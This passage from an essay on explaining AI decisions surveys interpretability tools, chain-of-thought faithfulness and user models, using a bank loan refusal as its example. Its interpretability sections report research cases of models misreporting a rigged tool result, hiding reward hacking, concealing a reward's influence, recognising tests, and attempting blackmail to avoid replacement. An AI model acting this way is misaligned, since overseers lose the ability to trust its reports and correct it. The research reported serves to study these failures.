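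At the lower cost, an explainer with 3,000 concepts would not quite try them all. If ten were shared, the chance of missing all ten before stopping would be about 1 in 60,000. At the original cost, the same pair would stop after 19 attempts and fail about 94% of the time. A hundredfold fall in cost thus makes success nearly certain, even though neither party knows any more than before. A hundredfold rise in the value of the explanation would do the same, because only the ratio of cost to benefit matters.

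The limit therefore holds only while attempts to explain take a lot of resources relative to the explanation's value. AI systems can generate comparisons with very few resources, so one might expect the limit to disappear.

An explanation takes effort both to produce and to process. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a speaker who prefers useful messages that take little effort, and for simplicity it adds the two kinds of effort into a single number. Truong and colleagues also use a single number. This is reasonable for two people talking, since a minute of conversation takes a minute from each of them. It works less well when the explainer is an AI system, because AI reduces the effort of producing an explanation but not the effort of processing it.

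In the 19-failure example, suppose that half of the B/20 is the cost of producing an attempt and half is the applicant's effort in listening to it. If an AI system takes over from the engineer and cuts the production cost to a hundredth, the total falls only to about B/39.6. The pair now stops after 38 failures instead of 19, and with ten shared concepts, the chance of failure drops from 51% to about 25%. Further savings on production could add no more than an attempt or two, because nearly all of what remains is the applicant's share, in time and attention.

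Truong and colleagues come close to this point when they note that the person receiving the explanation often decides when to end it. Since an explainer can test a concept only by presenting it, an AI system can't search its network privately for the answer unless it predicts which concepts the person knows. Predicting this would change both the order of the search and the effort it takes.

The system could also save the applicant time by showing her a list of all 299 concepts, since she doesn't need a minute of conversation to notice that a word means nothing to her. At two seconds per concept, she would finish in ten minutes, whereas the one-minute attempts could take nearly five hours. Once she found a concept she shared with the system, she would still have to follow the links from it to the reason for the refusal. The model doesn't include the time this takes, which could easily exceed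 the search time if the chain of ideas is long.

People also turn down explanations for reasons other than time. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises experiments by the economist Alex Chan, published as a working paper in December 2025. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to divide a real, interest-free loan of 10,000 dollars between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI system had rated as high risk. About 80% chose to see the system's risk scores, but only about 45% accepted an explanation of them. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were keener than others to see the scores, yet more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if it might involve race or gender. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, this difference almost vanished. These participants seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable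 fact about their own decision. The model excludes such behaviour because it assumes that both parties want the explanation to succeed.

Chan's second experiment concerns the benefit, B. Participants considered a borrower whom the AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had studied full time for a professional certificate during the gap. The amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, even though this information should have made the explanation more valuable, since anyone who learned that the label came from the gap would now know to distrust it. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explicitly guided them through the reasoning. People who undervalue explanations like this will stop listening earlier than they should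 under the stopping rule, however easy the attempts become.

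## Whether tools can read a model's reasons out of its internals

Truong and colleagues assume that the explainer knows what the bank's system relied on and can put it into words. Interpretability tools are meant to make that assumption true, so their success alone wouldn't refute the argument. But if the tools fail, explanation fails before the search for a shared concept begins.

The tools below examine language models, networks that learn to predict text. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with a language model. The new model reads each application as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and writes "approve" or "refuse". For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The list after the last layer determines the next token. The engineer can print the list at any layer, but she needs to know what the numbers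 represent.

### Why single units mislead

A researcher might go through the numbers in a model's activations one at a time to find what each one tracks. This works only if every concept has its own number, and networks seem to store many more concepts than they have numbers. Under the superposition hypothesis, as described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), each concept corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, and an activation is the sum of the few patterns active at that moment.

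An invented case shows how this works, and why it causes trouble. Let the network store three concepts in two numbers:

| What applies to the applicant | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Financial strain | 1 | 0 |
| Short credit history | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent change of address | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Financial strain and short credit history | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

If only one concept applies, at full strength, the pair of numbers identifies it. But an engineer who sees only that the first number is 0.5 can't tell whether the applicant has financial strain and a short credit history, or just moderate strain. Two zeros could mean that none of the three concepts applies or that all of them do. Setting the first number to zero to see what it does would be just as misleading, because that would disturb all three concepts at once.

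Such collisions are frequent with only two numbers. A residual stream has thousands, which leaves room for a very large number of patterns that barely overlap, so collisions are rare as long as few concepts are active together. The engineer therefore has to look for patterns without knowing how many there are or what they represent.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers try to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn a long list of patterns, called features, and rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person or another model then works out what a feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

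An attribution graph, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is a diagram of how features connect in a model's computation of one response to one prompt. The method estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the response. It does this with gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Suppose a feature for missed payments has a strength of 4 on the applicant's file, and each extra unit would raise the score for "refuse" by 0.3. The feature's estimated contribution to that score is then 4 × 0.3, or 1.2. The engineer can use the diagram to follow the main routes from the application to the refusal.

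In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to check why, in one case, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't report a tool's result. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, using a code tool that its testers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions required accurate reporting. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem, before it used the tool. This early result and the tool's output both influenced the final answer, but the early result did so more strongly.

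The links in such a graph are estimates based on small changes. If the influence of missed payments levels off after the second one, the gradient at the fourth will understate the effect of the first two. The graph is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the features and observing the effect.

A graph also can't show a concept that is missing from the list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this problem with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did. One error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual quirks, including the chocolate, but none for the idea connecting them. Each graph covers only one prompt, which is too little for the regulator. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)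 says that the output of both tools still takes work to interpret.

### Descriptions in plain language

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose instead of a list of features. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and estimates the original activation from it. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

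If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained measures how accurate a reconstruction is. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8 on three of Anthropic's models.

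This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method has led to at least one explanation that its users could confirm. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and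 they later found data that matched.

For a causal test, the researchers used a couplet whose first line is about a man grabbing a carrot. Opus 4.6 normally rhymes it with "rabbit", and the description already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese throughout the description, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference between the two. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines came out garbled.

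The same experiment supports a finding from attribution graphs, a quite different tool. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to show that an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, plans this rhyme in advance, and to locate the layer where it does so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues swapped in the mouse activation at that layer, Haiku 3.5 consistently ended the couplet with "mouse".

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about details, and a statement that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. But the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Anyone can easily check a claim about the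 text against the text itself, but there is no equivalent source for checking a claim about the model's reasons.

Another reason to doubt such claims is that the verbalizer is also a language model and could add plausible inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Before the main training, it learns to write descriptions by imitating summaries from another model, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. In the loan case, a verbalizer might write that the applicant's debts look worrying because it would expect that remark in a loan file, regardless of what the bank's model had relied on.

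A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that a description captures 70% of the model's reasons. Variance measures how large a pattern is, and a small pattern can have a large effect on the answer. The Jacobian lens provides evidence of this.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the patterns that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one token would alter the final residual stream at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

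$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. This table of rates of change is a Jacobian. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final step, which converts a residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

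A pattern can lead to a word in one context by coincidence. Averaging across many contexts picks out the patterns that tend to make the model say the word, now or later. The J-space consists of the activations that can be built from a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25.

One prompt in the study reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. On 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer matching the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

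The spider pattern might have contained a trace of the number 8, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers as well as the animals, at different depths in the network. Swapping the animals took effect considerably earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

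The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. To find out how much it matters, the researchers constructed representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Although the remainder had most of the variance, swapping it changed the answer in only 28% of trials, compared with 61% for the J-space part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part of the concept fixed, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

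The engineer may be able to find the decisive step in a small part of the activation, but a tool that reproduces most of the activation could still miss that step. So neither a natural language autoencoder's 60–80% nor the J-space's 10% measures how much of a decision she has explained.

### Computation that never reaches words

To see what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word patterns from Sonnet 4.5 at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would disrupt its internal steps and not just its output. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider dropped almost to zero. Translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on answering multiple-choice questions,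 judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage.

In a more precise experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

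This result is a problem for reading a model's decisions off the lens. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, including the one where changing it made no difference. After the swap, the model misreported the language but kept writing correctly in the real one. Its report and its behaviour drew the same kind of information from different places.

Sometimes the information a model uses doesn't appear in the lens. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. It breaks the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appear in the lens. If someone asks for the length of a line, numbers do appear, and changing them changes the answer. So a model may be able to state a quantity on request even though the form it uses to answer played no part in its earlier behaviour.

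A loan refusal could well work like the line breaks. Judging whether a loan file looks risky resembles judging whether a film review is positive, which Sonnet 4.5 could do without its J-space. The lens might show "debt" and "risk" as the bank's model writes "refuse", while the refusal depends on patterns not linked to any word. To check, the engineer would have to remove the patterns for those words and see whether the decision changed. If it didn't, she would know that the words weren't the reason for the refusal, but she still wouldn't know the actual reason.

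The bank's original scoring network would be even harder to interpret. It has no vocabulary, so a lens would have no words to rank, and a copy of the network couldn't write descriptions. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs don't need a model that produces language, but someone has to find out what their features mean.

In humans, too, most processing never becomes available for report. The neuroscientific theory behind the study holds that information becomes reportable when it enters a shared "global workspace" that many specialised processes can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, consider the result a landmark and see close parallels with the brain, including the split between flexible reasoning and routine processing. They also point out differences. For instance,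 loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They suspect that the count of 25 active words is too high, since many of the words may be facets of one idea.

Their comparison suggests that people may be holding machines to a standard they don't meet themselves. Human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and Dehaene and Naccache cite "choice blindness" experiments, which show that people can misunderstand their own decisions. But this doesn't help the loan applicant much, because the model's explanation is still unreliable even if a loan officer's might be too.

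Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find words, which could partly explain why it finds them, but nothing in the design ensured that changing "spider" to "ant" would change a calculation about legs. The design is a more serious concern when the lens finds nothing. Swaps of number words often failed, and the researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them inside its real workspace in a form that the lens can't read. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They admit that they can't predict whether a model will use the J-space for a new task.

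The evidence also comes mostly from one company's study of its own models. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's team, which ran new experiments in response, so their commentary is not a fully independent check. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

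### What models write about their own reasoning

Asking the model for its reasons would be much simpler. Many language models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. The bank could keep this text and show it to the applicant, but it might not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

There is good reason to think that a model's written reasoning on long problems is at least partly faithful. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it has to write something down and read it back. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the J-space did much less damage to Sonnet 4.5's performance on school-level maths problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, so the model evidently relied partly on the written steps. But a one-word decision about a loan may fit within a single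 pass, in which case nothing forces the model to write down what led to it.

Models don't always mention what influences them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that implied a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and changed the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This was a toy problem, and the effect depended on small details of the set-up. It didn't seem to occur with the public version of the model.

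Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a larger measurement of whether models recognise that they are being tested. They took responses from 16 standard evaluations, described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response if any description referred to a test. The share counted was above 5% on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share was 4% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged cases were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers don't treat these shares as estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test, but the shares fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic.

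One evaluation showed the reverse. It places the model in a fictional company where it can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an employee. Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them, apparently because the descriptions sampled only 50 tokens of a response that runs to thousands. So a written chain of thought can contain relevant information that an interpretability tool misses.

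Gurnee and colleagues used a version of the same scenario to test whether such a suspicion affects behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71% of its responses that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After they removed word patterns such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", only 3% of the responses mentioned a test, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. So the suspicion it had written down was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, because the model still refused in the other 167 runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

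A model's explanations after a decision are probably less reliable than its working beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. They then asked again, but wrote the opening of the model's answer so that it chose the option the model had rejected. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When the opening contained a factual error or a plainly wrong claim about someone else's preference, the model argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. Just after the imposed choice, the word "BUT" was prominent in the lens, though the model hardly ever objected.

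The model was giving reasons for a choice it had not made. This doesn't prove that it invents reasons for its own choices, but it does show that a fluent justification is weak evidence, because the bank's model might justify approving the same applicant just as fluently. Dehaene and Naccache mention a similar finding from Anthropic's work in 2025, that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with the method it used.

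### How far the tools can go

The biological style of research that Kästner and Crook proposed has had some success. Researchers have found an intermediate step in a model's calculation, replaced it, and correctly predicted the new answer. They have also traced a strange behavior to faulty training data. For the model with the hidden aim, automated investigators with access to a natural language autoencoder could discover the aim without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

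Natural language autoencoders need much more computing than the Jacobian lens. The lens needs one table per layer, which researchers compute once, and each reading then takes a single multiplication. Training an autoencoder for a mid-sized public model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation also yields about 500 tokens of text, so describing every token of a 2,000-token loan file at one layer would produce about a million tokens, the length of several novels. Somebody would have to read them or trust another model to summarise them. This is a current limit, and cheaper computing would ease part of it, but it would not reduce the amount of text to read.

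The tools' results also depend on which layer they read. One natural language autoencoder read the model with the hidden aim at a point just before the middle layer, and its descriptions revealed the aim. Others read the model two-thirds of the way through and produced descriptions that mentioned specific quirks but not the aim behind them. An auditor who didn't already know what to look for could easily have chosen the wrong layer and concluded that there was nothing to find. The Jacobian lens shows little that anyone can interpret in the first third of a network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether that part has no reportable concepts or the lens can't detect them.

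A tool can be very useful to an engineer and still be inadequate for a regulator. If the lens shows that a postcode influenced one refusal, and a swap confirms it, the engineer has learned something definite. The regulator wants to know that postcodes never influence refusals, which would require a tool that misses nothing. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan, partly because a model could practise a behaviour until it no longer passed through the J-space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be impossible to verbalize. In their example, a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that other methods can detect.

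None of this proves that the gaps must remain, unlike the mathematical arguments about the length of explanations and the difficulty of finding circuits. For instance, the lens reads only concepts with single-token names, but its inventors have begun to extend it to phrases. Computation without words looks harder to overcome, but this limit seems conditional because it depends on how developers train their models.

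One experiment suggests that training can create a reason that a model can state and that also governs its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only on its answers. They then tested it without interruption on tasks where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the lens, and when the researchers removed the patterns for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same patterns from the original model made no difference.

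If this worked for loans, the bank could train a model to make its decisions through named concepts, then use swaps to check that those concepts determine the outcome. It wouldn't need a tool that could read every possible network. Nobody has shown that this approach would work for a practised, one-step judgement, or how it would affect accuracy.

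## Whether the explainer has to search blindly

The formula for the average search assumes that the bank's engineer, once she knows why the network refused the loan, tries concepts on the applicant at random. In their introduction, Truong and colleagues describe an explainer who works with an estimate of what the explainee knows. In the model, though, that estimate covers only the size of the overlap, so it affects when she gives up but not the order in which she tries her concepts.

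The argument's second premise is that the explainer doesn't know in advance which concepts the explainee holds. This is true if it means that she can't be certain, but the formula applies only if she has no idea at all, which is hard to believe. For example, an engineer explaining a decision to a bank customer would try monthly rent before matrix multiplication, because the customer is more likely to understand it.

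### How good a user model has to be

Suppose the engineer has a user model and uses it to rank her 299 untried concepts by how likely the applicant is to know them. Eight of the ten shared concepts are among the top 30, and she tries those 30 in random order. The search works as before, but in a much smaller pool. Since the formula counts the target as well as the candidates, the average is

$$E(T) = \frac{30 + 1}{8 + 1} \approx 3.4$$

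draws instead of 27. The first attempt succeeds 27% of the time, up from 3.3%. A pair who give up after 19 failures would fail about once in 35,000 conversations, where a blind pair would fail in half of them.

The user model in this example isn't even very good, since 22 of its 30 top picks are wrong. The table shows the results for worse models.

| Shared concepts among the 30 tried first | Average search | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
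|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4 draws | 2% |
| 5 | 5.2 draws | 11% |
| 3 | 7.8 draws | 28% |
| 1 | 15.5 draws | 67% |
| 0 | 54.5 draws | 100% |
| No list, random order | 27.3 draws | 71% |

If the engineer picked her 30 concepts at random, the list would contain one shared concept on average. A user model that yields a list with three is only modestly better than chance, but it still cuts the search by more than two thirds. The risk is that the list contains none, in which case she wastes 30 attempts before she starts on the concepts that could work.

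### Finding a way through a sparse network

Sparse networks can also make explanation easier, because their links help the explainer guess what a person knows. Someone who knows one concept is likely to know its neighbours too. In a complete graph, every concept is a neighbour of every other, so the links give the explainer no information.

How much such clues help depends on how the links are distributed. The standard illustration is an experiment the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the 1960s, in which people in Nebraska tried to get a letter to a stranger in Massachusetts. Each person could pass it only to someone they knew on first-name terms. Short chains were common, and people were good at finding them even though nobody could see the whole network.

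A mathematical model published in 2000 shows when this is possible. In the model, people live on an n-by-n grid. Each knows their nearest neighbours and one more distant person, and the chance of knowing a given person at distance r is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. Whoever holds the letter knows where the target lives but not who knows whom, and passes it to the acquaintance who lives closest to the target.

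If α is 0, the distant acquaintance could be anyone on the grid. Short chains exist, but people can't find them, and the delivery time grows at least as fast as $n^{2/3}$ whatever method they use. If α is large, hardly anyone knows a person far away, so the letter takes a long time to arrive. The delivery time stays within a fixed multiple of $(\log n)^2$ only when α is exactly 2. Enlarging the grid from a thousand people a side to a million multiplies $n^{2/3}$ by 100 but $(\log n)^2$ by only 4.

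The exponent is 2 because the number of people who live between r and 2r steps away grows as $r^2$. If the chance of knowing each of them shrinks as $1/r^2$, the two effects cancel, and the distant acquaintance is about equally likely to be across the street, across town or across the country. Wherever the letter is, its holder has a roughly $1/\log n$ chance of being able to halve the remaining distance. Reaching the target takes about $\log n$ halvings of about $\log n$ steps each, or about $(\log n)^2$ steps in total.

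A guided search through a sparse network can therefore be far quicker than a blind search through a complete one, whose length grows in proportion to the number of concepts if the overlap stays the same. However, the letter's holders know where it is going, while the engineer needs a user model to learn where in her network the applicant's knowledge lies. With the same user model, she would do even better in a complete network, because she could jump straight to the most likely concept. So Truong and colleagues are right that extra links don't hurt an explainer whose information stays the same. But real explainers don't necessarily do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes an explainer who can move freely but has no information about where to go.

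### What people do when they can see the links

In *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (2012), the Stanford computer scientists West and Leskovec tested how well people find their way through a real network of concepts. They analysed more than 30,000 rounds of an online game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. In one round, a player had to get from the dik-dik, a small antelope, to Albert Einstein. The player went through the articles on water, electron and quantum mechanics, with one wrong turn at atom.

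The network had about 4,000 articles, and the shortest route took a median of three clicks. Players who finished took a median of four, or five counting clicks they later undid. The players' figures are too low because they leave out the 54% of games that players abandoned, with about one in ten giving up at each step. Correcting for these missing games raises the median to six.

Most players first jumped from an article with about 30 links to a hub, an article with 80 to 100. They then moved to articles more and more similar to the target. West and Leskovec think this works because Wikipedia's links come close to the pattern that makes a network easy to navigate. The chance that an article links to the r-th most similar article falls roughly as 1/r, which corresponds to α = 2 on the grid when articles are ranked by similarity instead of distance.

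Players also preferred safe routes to short ones. In most subject areas, they most often finished by approaching the target through articles on the same subject, and these games were less efficient than average. Routes through another subject, often geography, tended to be shorter. An expert who explains credit scoring through other credit-scoring concepts may be making the same mistake.

Quite a crude sense of direction is enough for this. West and Leskovec (2012), in *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks*, wrote simple programs that chose links by a few numbers, such as how many words a linked article had in common with the target. The programs had no general knowledge and could not reason. On 1,200 tasks that people had also played, the best of them took about 1.5 times the optimal number of steps, while people took twice the optimum. A program that ignored the target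 and always went to the best-connected article took 20 times the optimum.

People did worse than the programs partly because they stuck to their plans. Even when the target was one click away, they clicked its link only 83% of the time, and West and Leskovec suspect they were skimming the page for the links they expected. *Milgram's experiment in the knowledge space* (2024) summarises other research, which found that players' earlier choices bias their later ones and that players sometimes choose at random, especially at the start. An engineer set on explaining the refusal through statistics could likewise overlook the household budget.

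All these players knew their destination, which an explainer doesn't. Evidence that strangers make similar associations would be more useful to the engineer, because she could then guess at the applicant's associations from her own. Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026) looked for such evidence in 70,770 rounds of the same game in *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*. They measured how soon the routes of players who passed through a given article parted. People stayed together longer than simulated walkers did. The number of links in an article accounted for 51–71% of the variation in how widely the simulated walkers spread out, but only 24–36% for people. Players evidently shared habits that the layout of the links didn't impose on them, even though they never communicated.

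Bertics and colleagues conclude that people's routes also go beyond what their models of language statistics predict. The test was weak because the walkers that were supposed to use meaning hardly did. One of them favoured articles whose titles resembled the target's, but its choices were 99.6% as random as picking every link with equal probability. A walker that always took the most similar link would have been a stronger comparison. The shared habits still help explainers by providing a default user model for somebody the explainer has never met. It is less clear how far this carries over from people who play the game to an engineer and a loan applicant.

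### Programs that keep a model of the listener

Several research groups have built user models into explanation techniques. In *SNAPE-PM*, Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025) describe a program that explains the board game Quarto, in which each player chooses the piece the opponent must play. The program stores the rules as a network of facts and estimates how well the user understands each one. It also keeps running estimates of the user's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to cooperate.

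After every statement, the user can click a smiley, type a question or do nothing. The program uses the response to update its estimates by Bayesian inference. For instance, positive feedback raises the estimate of expertise, while slow typing with many deletions suggests a high mental load. The program then sets up a new decision problem from these estimates, simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible move, and picks the best move. It can present a new fact, go deeper into an old one or answer a question.

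The program can present a new fact as a plain statement or as a comparison with a game the user may know, such as chess. Let E be the estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and c the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3. The expected understanding is

$$\text{statement: } \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.5\,E}{c}\right) \qquad \text{comparison: } \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{E^2}{c}\right)$$

The two are equal when E is 0.5. For a simple fact and a beginner with an expertise of 0.3, a statement scores 0.575 and a comparison 0.545, so the program should state the rule. For an experienced player with an expertise of 0.8, a statement scores 0.70 and a comparison 0.82, so the comparison is better.

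Robrecht and colleagues tested the program on five simulated users, with 140 conversations each. Explanations took an average of 135 exchanges for an attentive expert and 482 for a struggling beginner. The program mostly gave the experts new facts and spent more of its time with the beginners on facts it had already presented. But it favoured comparisons for all five users, including two beginners whose estimated expertise averaged about 0.47, just under the threshold below which its formula switches to plain statements. Fluctuations in the estimates may explain this.

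These results show that the program treats different users differently, but they don't show that anyone learns more from it. The simulated users gave random feedback with fixed probabilities and had no understanding to improve. However, Robrecht and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which an earlier version of the program improved real users' understanding.

The program's user model estimates how much the user knows about board games in general, and it draws its comparisons from a set of four games. An excellent chess player who had never heard of Uno might get a comparison with Uno. To shorten the engineer's search for a shared concept, a user model has to predict which concepts somebody knows, and a general level of expertise is only a rough guide to that.

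Bayesian teaching starts from the beliefs that the explainee will form. As *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets it out, the method has a learner model, $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$, which is the probability that the learner will reach the conclusion Θ after seeing the explanation x. The teacher then prefers explanations that make the right conclusion likely:

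$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here P(x) is how readily the teacher would use that explanation anyway.

Suppose the bank's network looks at debt relative to income, but the engineer believes that the applicant gives this theory a probability of only 20% and otherwise suspects that total debt is what counts. The engineer can show the applicant one past case. In the first, the bank refused someone with large debts and a small income. Both theories predict this equally well, so the applicant stays at 20%. In the second, the bank approved someone with large debts and a very large income. If the correct theory gives this outcome a 90% chance and the other theory 10%, the applicant moves to

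$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

If there is no other reason to prefer either case, the formula selects the second with a probability of 0.69/(0.69 + 0.20), or about 78%. For an applicant who already leaned 80% towards the correct theory, the probability would be only 55%, because either case would leave that person mostly right. The engineer can therefore use the learner model to decide which case to choose and to see how much the choice matters.

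People seem to need this sort of help. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that participants without an explanation expected an AI system to classify things as they would. Participants who saw examples selected by Bayesian teaching relied less on this assumption and predicted the system's judgements better. The most useful kind of example depended on what participants already knew. Whole examples helped them predict correct judgements about unfamiliar cases, while maps of the parts that mattered helped them notice the system's errors in familiar categories.

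This is better evidence than a simulation because real people had to predict what the system would do. It shows the value of choosing examples with a learner in mind, but it doesn't test the value of adjusting an explanation to one person during a conversation. To test that, researchers would have to give a second group the same material in a fixed order for the same length of time.

### Asking the model to do the explaining

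Large language models could keep a user model without anyone designing its parts. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should explain itself in a conversation, taking the initiative and forming a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands. This picture may be implicit. If a user says early on that gravitational waves are new to them, the model can take this into account later because the remark is still in the conversation. Or the model could maintain an explicit map of what the user has and hasn't understood.

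Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind also describe the alternative, and it closely resembles blind search. A model with no information about its user can put a lot of computation into a single perfect explanation, but the explanation is largely a guess at what the user needs. They think this approach depends on luck or verbosity and becomes inefficient once the subject is complicated.

They illustrate their proposal with hypothetical examples and acknowledge its difficulties. Even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project will prefer different kinds of explanation, and a language model's answers can change substantially with small changes in the question. Since the user's replies help shape the explanation, researchers will find it hard to repeat a conversation or isolate what made it work. They could use a second language model in place of the user, but they would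 have to assume that it can imitate a person's gaps in knowledge.

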